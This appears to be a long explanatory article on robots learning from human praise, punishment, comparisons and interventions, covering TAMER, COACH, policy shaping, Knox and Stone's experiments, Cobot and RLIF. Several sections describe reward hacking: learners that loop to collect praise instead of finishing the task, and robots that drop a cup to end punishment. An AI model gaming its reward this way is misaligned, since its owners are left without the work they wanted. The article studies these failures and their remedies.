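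Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two simulated tasks, with teachers who knew nothing about the algorithm. Human feedback made early learning much faster but didn't lead to better final performance. Nine people taught TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. No other learning method in the comparison was clearing more than five by then, although one cleared over 586,000 after 3,000 games. Nineteen people trained TAMER on Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Over the first five episodes, it did better on average than a conventional algorithm tuned for 20 episodes, and the two performed about equally after that.

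The approach relies heavily on the teacher's foresight. If the owner can't tell that a way of stacking cups will topple the pile an hour later, TAMER won't learn this on its own. Knox and Stone left open how to handle hidden behaviour or delayed results. VI-TAMER, a later version, plans ahead, which again raises the question of how to discount human reward. The credit window also covers only past actions, so *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* extended TAMER to intended actions.

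### How far should the robot trust its teacher?

An algorithm that adds human feedback to a programmed reward needs a number for how much the feedback is worth, such as whether one "no" is as bad as losing a game or only as bad as wasting a second. Griffith and colleagues had to try feedback values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for their comparison methods, and found that the best choice depended on how reliable the teacher was. Their own method, Advise, needs only an estimate of that reliability, $C$.

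The comparison used small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher whose reliability could be controlled. On a scale where 0 means learning without a teacher and 1 is the maximum possible, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man when the teacher labelled every action correctly, while reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the game's reward, scored 0.54. In Frogger the scores were 0.45 and 0.11. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well in Pac-Man as learning without a teacher (−0.01), but reward shaping did much worse (−0.47). However, when the teacher gave feedback on half the actions and 80% of it was correct, a method that used the feedback to bias the choice of action beat Advise in Pac-Man by 0.25 to 0.13.

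Reward shaping also produced endless loops when feedback was rare or inconsistent. In Frogger, the researchers had to limit the human reward to 1 to prevent them. In Pac-Man, the learner went back and forth between two squares until a ghost chased it away.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting "right" and "wrong" labels turns them into values. This is arithmetically true, since each label raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount, about 2.2 when $C$ is 0.9. More importantly, though, Advise never adds the labels up over future steps, so praise for walking in a circle can't make the circle attractive.

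The estimate of $C$ can be wrong. If the designer sets it near 0.5, the robot almost ignores its teacher. If she sets it to 1, a single mistaken "no" rules out an action completely, and if the robot never tries the handle again, its owner has no chance to take the "no" back. Griffith and colleagues found that an overestimate sped up learning in their games, but they warn that it can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is very infrequent.

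Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), before *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticised the policy-shaping experiments for using a simulated teacher instead of people. The volunteers judged videos of Pac-Man games, and a learner then used their judgements while playing 1,000 games. On one board it averaged 426 points with no teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the human teachers. On the other board the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

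People did better because the simulated teacher knew only one way to win and marked other good moves as wrong. So it is risky to assume that exactly one action is right. Under that assumption, our robot would treat a complaint about the rim as strong evidence that the handle is right, even if the handle were cracked.

Policy shaping has two other weaknesses. It treats labels as independent, but an owner who misjudges a grip once will probably misjudge it again, as Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge. The basic version also ignores severity, so a horrified "No!" counts the same as a mild one. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) extended the idea to neural networks and continuously varying situations. The extended version matched or beat other methods on average, but again only in simulation.

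### Does the same action always deserve the same feedback?

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that the teacher's opinion of an action doesn't depend on what else the robot does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by having Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told some workers that their dog was already "bad" at the task, others that it was "alright" and others that it was "good". For two rounds each dog behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

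The researchers compared feedback on the first step of that route, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was 9.8 among people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 among those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good. People tended to praise the step if they saw it as an improvement and punish it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. Suppose a third way to hold the cup, by its body, leads to a return of 0.6, while the handle leads to 1 and the rim to 0.2. If the robot nearly always takes the rim, holding the body has an advantage of about 0.4 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always takes the handle, the same hold has an advantage of about −0.4 and deserves punishment. An owner who praises the hold three times early on and punishes it three times later is therefore consistent, but in policy shaping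 her six labels cancel out and leave the probability that the hold is right at 0.5.

The dog experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on the dog's current policy than that it equals the advantage. An action that the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, so feedback from people with an "alright" dog should have averaged zero. Instead they punished it, at least as harshly as people whose dog had got worse. Perhaps they were frustrated that the dog wasn't improving, but they seem to have compared it with something better than its current behaviour.

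COACH relies on a theorem about policy gradients, which are methods that repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected return. If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH's update follows this direction and reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But the teacher can't see the policy and has to estimate it from what the robot does. The teacher may also give simple right-or-wrong marks, or judge only the immediate result. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) finds that COACH can behave sub-optimally whether feedback is based on the policy, on rewards or on advantages. It proposes a variant, E-COACH, and proves that this variant converges under all three types of feedback.

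### When the praise stops

Teachers tend to praise less as a learner improves. Suppose our robot has learned from enthusiastic praise to take the handle. The owner now either says nothing when it does so, or says "good" with less enthusiasm than before. The methods respond as follows:

| The −1 or +1 counts as | Owner falls silent | Owner gives weaker praise |
|---|---|---|
| a reward | value of the grip sinks towards 0, if silence counts as 0 | value sinks towards the smaller number |
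| a target for prediction (TAMER) | no change | predicted score sinks towards the smaller number |
| a label (policy shaping) | no change | robot becomes more certain |
| an advantage (COACH) | no change | grip becomes slightly more likely |

The reward learner has the most trouble. If it has never tried the rim, the rim's value is still 0, so a long enough silence will leave the two grips almost equal in value and nearly erase what the robot learned. An earlier punishment for the rim would prevent this. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that some systems have successfully treated human feedback as reward, including one that learned to control a prosthetic arm and another that learned to take part in an online chat room. But the chat-room researchers reported difficulties as users' feedback dwindled.

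TAMER ignores silence because, as Knox and Stone point out, the teacher may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. But weaker praise for an action can make TAMER less likely to repeat it, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the total TAMER had learned to predict for staying, so it lowered that prediction below the score for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

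This demonstration was part of a larger trial. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. COACH applied each signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to what it had done before that. For +1 and −1, the weight halved with about every half second further back. For +4, it halved with nearly every four minutes, so one press could reward everything the robot had done since training began.

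With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes: following the ball, hiding from it, keeping a set distance from it, going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, and driving to the cylinder. For the last one, the trainer used a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then luring it to the cylinder with the ball and pressing +4. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three that involved just the ball. While learning about the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball.

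These are the most direct comparisons on a physical robot, but they are qualitative, and the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked. COACH also had one advantage, since TAMER had no equivalent of the +4 button. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw images and compared it with a similar extension of TAMER, but in the video game Minecraft, not on a robot.

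### What can a robot learn from silence?

Ignoring silence is safe, but it discards information if the owner's silence depends on what the robot does. Counting silence as 0 doesn't help much. In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues ask whether a learner should repeat an action that received 0, since 0 is better than −1, or try another, since that might receive +1. They conclude that the choice depends on the teacher.

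The fullest version of their model is in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015). A teacher decides whether an action was right and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. If she thinks it was right, she says nothing with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she says nothing with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is therefore

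$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$
$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Suppose our owner judges correctly 90% of the time, and exactly one of the two grips is right. If she usually praises good grips but seldom punishes bad ones ($\mu^+ = 0.1$, $\mu^- = 0.9$), silence after the rim grip lowers the chance that this grip is right from 0.5 to 0.18. If she seldom praises and usually punishes, the same silence raises the chance to 0.82. If she is equally likely to stay silent after good and bad grips, the chance remains 0.5. An explicit "no" lowers it to 0.1 in all three cases, just as in policy shaping.

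Loftin and colleagues looked for these habits in people who taught a virtual dog to chase rats off a field. In 125 of 227 training sessions, people responded to most of the right moves but to fewer than half of the wrong ones. They responded to most moves of both kinds in 93 sessions and mainly punished in only six. But the researchers had recruited dog trainers, who often learn to reward and not to punish. In later sessions on Mechanical Turk, about 86% of the teachers gave both kinds of feedback freely. Whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference.

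The SABL algorithm has to know the teacher's habits in advance, while I-SABL infers them as it learns. For example, if the teacher has clearly shown which move is right in some situations, I-SABL can check how often she stayed silent there after right and wrong moves. In the first user study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a learner modelled on TAMER and 19% for one that counted silence as zero reward.

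This result shows less about silence than it seems to, because SABL was set to assume a teacher who is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong moves, so it ignored silence too. Its lead must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. For example, it counted only the last key press for each move, so people could correct a mistake. The second study is better evidence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. However, only 26 people finished training a learner, and they came from dog-training forums, where silence probably carries more information. In simulations that Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues describe in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), I-SABL's lead grew as the teacher's habits became more unbalanced.

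In the user studies, the dog's moves also had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so teachers never had to think about long-term consequences. Some teachers changed their habits during a session. Of the 64 sessions in the first study that began with mostly praise, ten ended with a balance of praise and punishment. A robot that had learned to take such a teacher's silence as "wrong" would then start to make mistakes.

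Cederborg and colleagues found the opposite in their Pac-Man experiment. Their volunteers were silent about 30% of the time, and the learner did better when it took silence as approval, even when the researchers had told the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. The videos may explain this. They showed better-than-random play, so marking every move as good also worked better than marking every move as bad. If a robot is already fairly competent, silence probably follows a good action just because most of its actions are good.

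### Taking the action back

Like the methods above, the one Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal presented in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007) changes what the robot will do next time, but it also changes what the robot does immediately. It builds on their finding that people use praise and punishment differently. As Griffith and colleagues describe the method, a punished learner updates its values as usual and then returns to its previous state.

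Our robot would lower the value of the rim grip, let go of the cup and move its hand back. It would then face the same choice again, with the handle now looking better, instead of carrying a badly held cup to the shelf. The owner would also see that her "no" had an effect, which Sophie's teachers could not see in the first kitchen study. According to a summary on the website CogSci Summaries, the undo response made people feel that the robot was paying attention, and the robot learned faster.

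Undoing an action works well for a simulated robot that picks things up and puts them down, but a physical robot can't undo a broken cup. If the owner's shout comes two seconds late, the robot may reverse a good movement, and if it is already halfway to the shelf, letting go would drop what it is carrying. If the owner shouted because her hand was in the way, she would want the arm to stop, so her shout is closer to an intervention than a punishment.

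### Rewards that change while the robot learns

There is one well-known way to add rewards without changing which policy is best. A designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to each reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a sequence of $n$ steps, the discounted additions sum to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. The total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, so the additions can't make it worthwhile to go round a loop collecting positive feedback. Human feedback seldom has this form. A "no" for gripping the rim is a judgement of an action rather than a difference in potential between two states, and Griffith and colleagues point out that rare or inconsistent feedback breaks the condition.

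The standard guarantee also requires potentials that stay the same over time, but the dog experiment suggests that teachers change their standards as the learner improves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the reward or guidance changes during training, including interactive feedback from people. It sorts them by whether they add to a task reward, replace it, or guide the learner in some other way.

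Part of the disagreement about punishment comes from whether the learner also had programmed rewards. Sophie and the Pac-Man players did, so if the algorithm misinterpreted a "no", they could still find out from those rewards that the cake had been baked or the game won. Misinterpretation mainly slowed their learning. TAMER and COACH, as tested here, had only the teacher's feedback, so misinterpreting it could leave them with a lasting mistake about the task.

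Bahrpeyma says the relationship between how fast the reward adapts and how stable the learner remains is unresolved. COACH has the same problem on the teacher's side. The teacher's feedback is supposed to refer to the robot's current policy, but the TurtleBot could change its policy about 30 times a second, while people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to a single movement. A smaller step size would give the teacher time to notice what the robot has learned, but she would have to say "no" more often.

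## What goes wrong when human reward is all the robot has?

A robot whose only reward is its owner's feedback may earn more by never finishing its task.

### Why praise can keep a robot from its goal

Suppose the robot is holding a cup four steps from the shelf. Its owner says "good", worth +1, each time it moves a step closer, and gives a mild "no", worth −0.5, each time it steps back. Placing the cup ends the episode, and the rewards end with it. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the shelf brings a return of

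$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 \approx 3.9$$

Stepping forward and back for ever brings

$$(1 - 0.5 \times 0.99)(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.505}{0.0199} \approx 25.4$$

The first bracket is the reward from one lap, and the second adds up the laps. A robot that maximises its return will therefore never deliver the cup. Each lap is a positive circuit, like the cartoon dog's laps through the garden.

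Extra praise at the shelf fixes this only if it is large. When the robot is one step away, it can still earn about 24.6 by turning back and looping, so placing the cup would have to earn more than that. If γ is 1, no finite reward is enough, because the loop's return is infinite.

A harsher "no" works better. If the robot receives −1 for stepping back, the loop's return falls to about 0.5 and the robot goes to the shelf. If the punishment is milder than about −0.97, the robot still gets a higher return by turning back at the last moment, but the owner has no way of knowing that.

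A designer can also lower the discount factor. At γ = 0 the robot compares only the immediate rewards, +1 and −0.5, at every step and walks to the shelf. In this example the loop is worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.82, so the 0.75 that Sophie the kitchen robot used would be low enough to avoid it.

The robot loops because finishing at the shelf ends the praise, so another option is to send it back to the start with another cup and keep the rewards going. Steady progress then earns +1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while the loop still earns only 25.4.

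These calculations assume that the owner keeps responding the same way indefinitely. A real owner would probably lose patience long before the fiftieth lap, so experiments have to show whether the problem still occurs with real people.

### Nineteen teachers who praised too much

Researchers already knew that badly designed programmed rewards could produce such loops. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone connected the loops with people's tendency to praise more than they punish. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER in two earlier studies, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. The trainers included eight Tetris teachers whose learners could hardly play.

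Knox and Stone's longer article reports six experiments. For the first, they reused feedback from 19 people who had trained TAMER on Mountain Car. They built a fixed model of each person's rewards, then trained a new learner to maximise the predicted rewards at various discount factors. The learner had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps each.

At γ = 1, the car never got out of the valley in time during the last 500 attempts with any of the 19 teacher models, which is the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19. At γ = 1, the car often did well at first, but its performance collapsed as it learned to collect more reward. For every teacher model, it collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the cars trained at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circles.

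However, these teachers had trained a learner that considered only immediate reward, and they might have taught a more far-sighted one differently. In the second experiment, teachers could respond to the learner they were training. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught Kermitbot, a simulated frog robot, to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1, and could press repeatedly for emphasis.

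Kermitbot used VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of the teacher's rewards, $\hat{R}_H$, with a standard planning method called value iteration. It repeatedly updates the value of each square:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\hat{R}_H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\right]$$

The designers supplied $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ leads from square $s$ to square $s'$. VI-TAMER updated all 30 squares about 40 times per move, so it nearly always had a near-optimal plan for the rewards it predicted. If it failed to reach the water, the learning objective was probably at fault rather than the planning.

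Each of the 42 teachers included in the analysis worked with one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1. Training stopped after Kermitbot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Success became rarer as the discount factor rose. Compared with a discount factor of 0, the drop was statistically significant at 0.9 and 1, but not at 0.7. The groups, of seven to ten people each, were too small to show exactly where the decline begins.

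Afterwards, the researchers checked each teacher's reward model for loops and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 (83.3%). (A preview earlier in the article gives 86.6%, but the results section and the original paper both give 35 of 42.) Half of the teachers who gave mostly punishment had created one too.

Some teachers evidently tried to adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, unlike the teachers in earlier studies. One teacher at 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. In Ho and colleagues' dog experiments, by contrast, teachers of looping learners didn't cut their rewards for intermediate steps. But a robot that wanders also gives its teacher more to punish, so the extra punishment doesn't necessarily mean that people had understood the loop.

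Within each group, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than those that reached it. The idea of a positive circuit helps explain this otherwise strange result.

### What happens if the task starts again?

The third experiment repeated the second, except that reaching the water sent Kermitbot back to the start, and its planning included the rewards that came afterwards. The analysis covered 107 teachers.

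The change removed most of the problem. Success rates were similar for all discount factors below 1, and the proportion of robots that reached the water all five times was highest at γ = 0.99. Robots that received more praise were no longer more likely to fail, and at the lower discount factors they were more likely to succeed. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of a robot learning from live human reward while giving substantial weight to the distant future.

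Generous rewards do less harm in a continuing task because adding the same amount $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy, so their order stays the same. In an episodic task, the same addition favours policies that take longer to finish.

A robot with γ = 0 had also learned the route, so the researchers tested whether there was any benefit to considering future reward. They used robots whose training had fully succeeded, and first started each one from each of ten squares that were not on the best route. Of the 19 robots trained with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten squares. Robots trained with lower discount factors did so less often, although they may also have had less experience of those squares.

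In the second test, the researchers blocked the usual route two squares below the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained with γ = 0.99 found another way, and ten failed. Only one of 12 succeeded at γ = 1, one of 14 at γ = 0.9, and none at lower values. A far-sighted robot can learn where its teacher wants it to go, while a myopic one learns which move she likes in each place and has little to guide it when a familiar move becomes impossible.

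### Robots that cannot plan for every situation

A household robot can't update the value of every possible arrangement of cups, arms and people 40 times per move, so most algorithms concentrate on situations the robot can reach soon. To test the effect of this, Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER, a version that simulates possible sequences of up to 40 moves from the current square and updates only the squares along them.

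In the continuing maze, the median robot first reached the water within 70 moves using VI-TAMER, compared with 250 using aVI-TAMER. The researchers suspect that praise again caused the delay. Every value starts at zero, and because most rewards are positive, the squares the robot has already considered soon look better than those it hasn't. It stays near them, which raises their values further. The teacher also can't praise moves near the water if the robot never gets there.

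Starting with high values everywhere would encourage the robot to explore. But it would then spend a long time doing things its teacher had just punished, and she might conclude that it wasn't learning.

aVI-TAMER did not clearly succeed more often when the task was continuing rather than episodic, but its learning may have been more stable. Of the robots that found the shortest route early, about 37% later relapsed in the continuing version and 78% in the episodic one, though these groups had only 11 and nine robots.

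A fifth experiment returned to the 19 Mountain Car teachers and used a learner that also favoured nearby situations. The continuing version did better than the episodic one at every discount factor γ from 0.3 upwards, by up to 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99. Performance still fell steadily above γ = 0.7. The best setting beat γ = 0 by about eight steps, which wasn't a significant difference.

Restarting the task therefore solves the problem for a robot with a good map and enough computing power to plan across all of it, but is at best a partial solution for other robots.

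### When punishment makes failure attractive

A teacher who mostly punishes causes the opposite problem. Suppose the shelf is ten steps away and the robot expects −0.5 for every step because its owner always criticizes it. With γ = 0.99, the return for delivering the cup is about −4.8. If the robot drops the cup immediately, the episode ends with a reward of −1, so dropping it is the better choice. The owner would have to punish the drop by more than about 4.8 to make delivery better.

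Constant punishment is an effective way to teach a task that can only end in success, because the robot can stop the punishment only by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone considered making all human reward negative for this reason. They rejected the idea because the designer would have to know in advance that every ending was good, and the teacher could no longer decide which endings she wanted.

The sixth experiment added a black pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, both the pit and the water ended the episode. In the continuing version, both sent Kermitbot back to the start. The discount factor was 0.99 throughout. The same arithmetic suggests restarting should help here too. A robot that fails on every move and receives −1 each time has a return of −100, while one that keeps working and receives −0.5 per step has a return of −50.

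Among the 59 teachers analyzed, VI-TAMER did better in the continuing task than in the episodic task, and better than aVI-TAMER in the continuing task, on all three measures of success. Four of these six differences were significant at the 5% level. So the continuing task still helped a good planner when failure was possible, although aVI-TAMER again gained little from it.

In the episodic version, the weaker planner, aVI-TAMER, was significantly more likely than VI-TAMER to reach the water ten times. Knox and Stone think this was because it was worse at finding the positive circuits. If so, improving a robot's planning without changing its learning objective could make the robot less useful.

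The problem can also arise when no person is giving the reward. Many learning algorithms assign zero value to whatever follows the end of an episode. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that this makes ending look bad when rewards are always positive and good when they are always negative. It proposes deliberately assigning a low value instead, which discourages ending and so should suit tasks where ending means failure.

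Robots that learn a reward from demonstrations can have the same bias. In adversarial imitation learning, one network estimates how closely the robot's behaviour resembles an expert's, and the algorithm turns that estimate into a reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that some common reward formulas are always positive, so the robot prolongs the episode, while others are always negative, so the robot tries to end it quickly. A robot can therefore seem to have learned a task only because the sign of its reward suited that task.

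### Comparisons don't settle whether finishing is good

Asking people which of two clips is better might seem to avoid the problem, since nobody gives the robot any numbers to collect. But the usual method uses the answers to work out a reward for each step, and then trains the robot to maximise it. It assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If $\hat{r}$ is the learned reward and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

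$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_{\sigma_1}\hat{r} \;-\; \sum_{\sigma_2}\hat{r}\right)}}$$

Suppose the robot learns that a step towards the shelf is worth −0.5 and a step back is worth −2. A clip with two steps forward totals −1, and a clip with one step forward and one back totals −2.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that the owner will choose the first clip about 82% of the time.

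Adding 1.5 to every step makes a step forward worth +1 and a step back −0.5, so the two clips total 2 and 0.5. The difference is still 1.5 and the prediction is still 82%. For clips of $n$ steps, adding any constant $c$ to every step raises both totals by $nc$ and leaves their difference unchanged. The algorithm therefore can't learn which set of rewards is right from comparisons between clips of equal length, however many it gets. But the first set sends the robot to the shelf, and the second is the feedback that kept it stepping back and forth at γ = 0.99.

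Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to the reward at every step matters only when episodes can differ in length. If all episodes are equally long, the constant changes every return by the same amount. The researchers suspect that this is partly why others often force episodes to a fixed length. In their own maze-like tasks, where episodes could end early, the usual method performed catastrophically without a fix, whether the preferences came from people or a simulation.

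*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tests that isolate the fault. The learner can move between two states for up to ten steps or leave early through a third. In one test every state is worth +1, so it should stay, and in the other every state is worth −1, so it should leave. Within either test, all clips of the same length have the same total reward, so comparing them teaches the learner nothing. The learner kept its random initial reward, and its performance over 15 runs ranged from expert to no better than chance, depending on whether that reward favoured staying or leaving.

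One fix is to add steps to the record after the task ends, with a reward that is always zero. If the task ends after one step in one clip and after two in the other, adding a constant to the reward for the real steps now raises the clips' totals by different amounts, so the owner's choice between them contains information about the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) recommends either this or a simpler approach, in which the robot treats the learned number as the advantage of an action and takes the action with the highest one. A constant can't change which action is highest, but the robot then relies on comparisons to learn the right action everywhere, much as TAMER relies on judgements.

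*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) instead fixes the sign of the reward, making all rewards negative in a landing task where episodes usually ended in success. This works if the designer knows whether an episode's end means success or failure, which Knox and Stone didn't want to assume.

Knox and colleagues prefer to change the assumption about what people are judging. In their model, people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones:

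$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best possible policy. If adding a constant makes it better to avoid the shelf, steps towards the shelf have regret, so the model predicts different choices from the owner. Her answers can then show which reward is right. The regret model also predicted real people's preferences better than the usual model in a simulated delivery task. It assumes that people can recognise a good action, which is less likely when they don't know the task well.

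People may also misjudge what would have happened after a clip ends. *SP3O* (2026), a method that learns from clips without a separate reward model, accounts for these errors. In its analysis, mistaken guesses about the future do the most harm when clips are very short, but longer clips leave fewer comparisons for the same amount of viewing and make the estimates noisier.

### Five months in an online living room

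In these experiments, a single teacher trained a learner for a few minutes. The chat agent Cobot instead took feedback from a community for five months, from 10 May to 10 October 2000 (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, *Cobot*). It ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world laid out as a mansion, and spent most of its time in the crowded Living Room.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start one of two kinds of roll call (a word game), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. A hug or a spank also counted, but for less. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, so about 95% of its actions got no feedback.

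Users wanted different things, so the researchers gave Cobot a separate set of learned values for each person. It chose its actions from a mixture of the policies for whoever was present. This prevented the users who gave the most feedback from determining all of its behavior. User M, for example, gave feedback on 594 actions, while 218 of the 254 users gave it on 20 or fewer.

Cobot learned that User M preferred roll calls. Its policy for her chose them 99% of the time, and its behaviour shifted towards them when she was in the room. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for that user chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. For most people, though, the learned policy remained close to random, because they had given too little feedback or had no consistent preferences.

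A mixture of policies is a reasonable compromise for small talk. It would be less useful to two people who disagree about which shelf the cups belong on, since the robot would put some on each.

The average reward per action fell during the experiment, which would normally mean that a learner was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. Users valued novelty, so an action that amused them at first could later irritate them. Satisfied users also stopped bothering to reward good actions or punish occasional mistakes. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger, because Users M and S both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned what they liked. The researchers admit that the effect of novelty was hard to measure, and they base that explanation largely on their own experience of LambdaMOO.

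Cobot's average reward was a poor measure of its performance because users might stop giving feedback when they were happy or when they were bored. The researchers instead compared the policy Cobot learned for each user with the feedback that user had given. This showed that Cobot had learned from past feedback, but not that people still wanted the same things. Cobot was also software in a community that enjoyed experimenting with artificial characters, and people in a household may be less patient with a robot.

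### What each remedy costs

Knox and Stone recommend a short horizon for current applications. It removes the reason to loop and turns learning into a simpler prediction problem. The main drawback is more work for the teacher, who has to judge individual moves because the robot can't work backwards from praise at the goal. If somebody leaves a chair in the robot's usual path, the teacher may have to teach it a new route.

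A continuing task lets the robot learn about the goal, and Knox and Stone recommend it for research on more capable learners. Sending the robot back to the start is easy in a simulation, but in a kitchen someone has to supply more cups, or the designer has to make the robot's planning count rewards from its next job. VI-TAMER also needed a model of where every action would lead, and the results for aVI-TAMER suggest that much of the benefit disappears when the robot can't plan across the whole task.

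Restarting does not rule out loops altogether either. The robot will choose whichever cycle gives the most reward per step, and that is the full journey only if the teacher rewards it consistently. Suppose the teacher praises the first and last of ten steps and says nothing in between, or when the robot steps back. The full journey yields a reward of 2 every ten steps, while going back and forth over the first step yields 1 every two, so the robot will go back and forth.

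A second source of reward can make finishing the task worthwhile even when the owner's feedback doesn't. Several of the systems that Knox and Stone review combined human and programmed reward, and some learned better than they did from programmed reward alone. But people often use human reward because they can't program a suitable one. The Cobot researchers, for example, would have struggled to write a formula for good conversation.

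Even a very simple programmed reward has to suit the teacher. In the four-step example, a penalty of 0.25 for every step would remove the gain from going back and forth. But if a less generous owner gives only 0.1 for each step forward and the shelf is ten steps away, the same penalty makes each step worth −0.15 and the whole journey about −1.4. If dropping the cup gives a total reward of −1, the robot will drop it.

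## Can a robot learn from being stopped or overridden?

When an owner grabs her robot's arm as it swings a cup towards the kettle, she shows that she objects, even if she says nothing. Her intervention works as an implied punishment, and giving this feedback takes no extra effort because she would have stepped in anyway to save the cup. If she watches and leaves the arm alone, that also suggests that its movements are acceptable so far.

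A stop, like a shouted "no", doesn't show exactly what the person objected to or what the robot should have done instead. A takeover partly shows what the robot should have done, but the person's movements may only be an emergency measure. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A self-driving car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid situations that require hard braking.

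### A penalty for needing help

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to every other action. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then maximises the return. The person can steer the robot for a few steps after intervening. Those actions join the training data, but the algorithm doesn't train the robot to copy them.

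The penalty also counts against earlier actions. Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a movement that always leads to an intervention ten steps later has a return of $-0.99^{10}$, about −0.90. The robot can therefore learn to keep away from the kettle, not just to swerve at the last moment.

All of this depends on when the person steps in. In the main model that Luo and colleagues used for simulated teachers, the teacher intervenes with a high probability, such as 0.95, whenever

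$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{teacher}}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{robot}}) + \delta$$

and with a low probability, such as 0.05, otherwise. $Q^{\text{ref}}$ represents the teacher's judgement of how good each action is, and $\delta$ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the teacher reacts. The teacher's own actions can be much worse than this judgement. A person may see that a peg is about to miss its hole without being able to steer it in by remote control.

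Under this model, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

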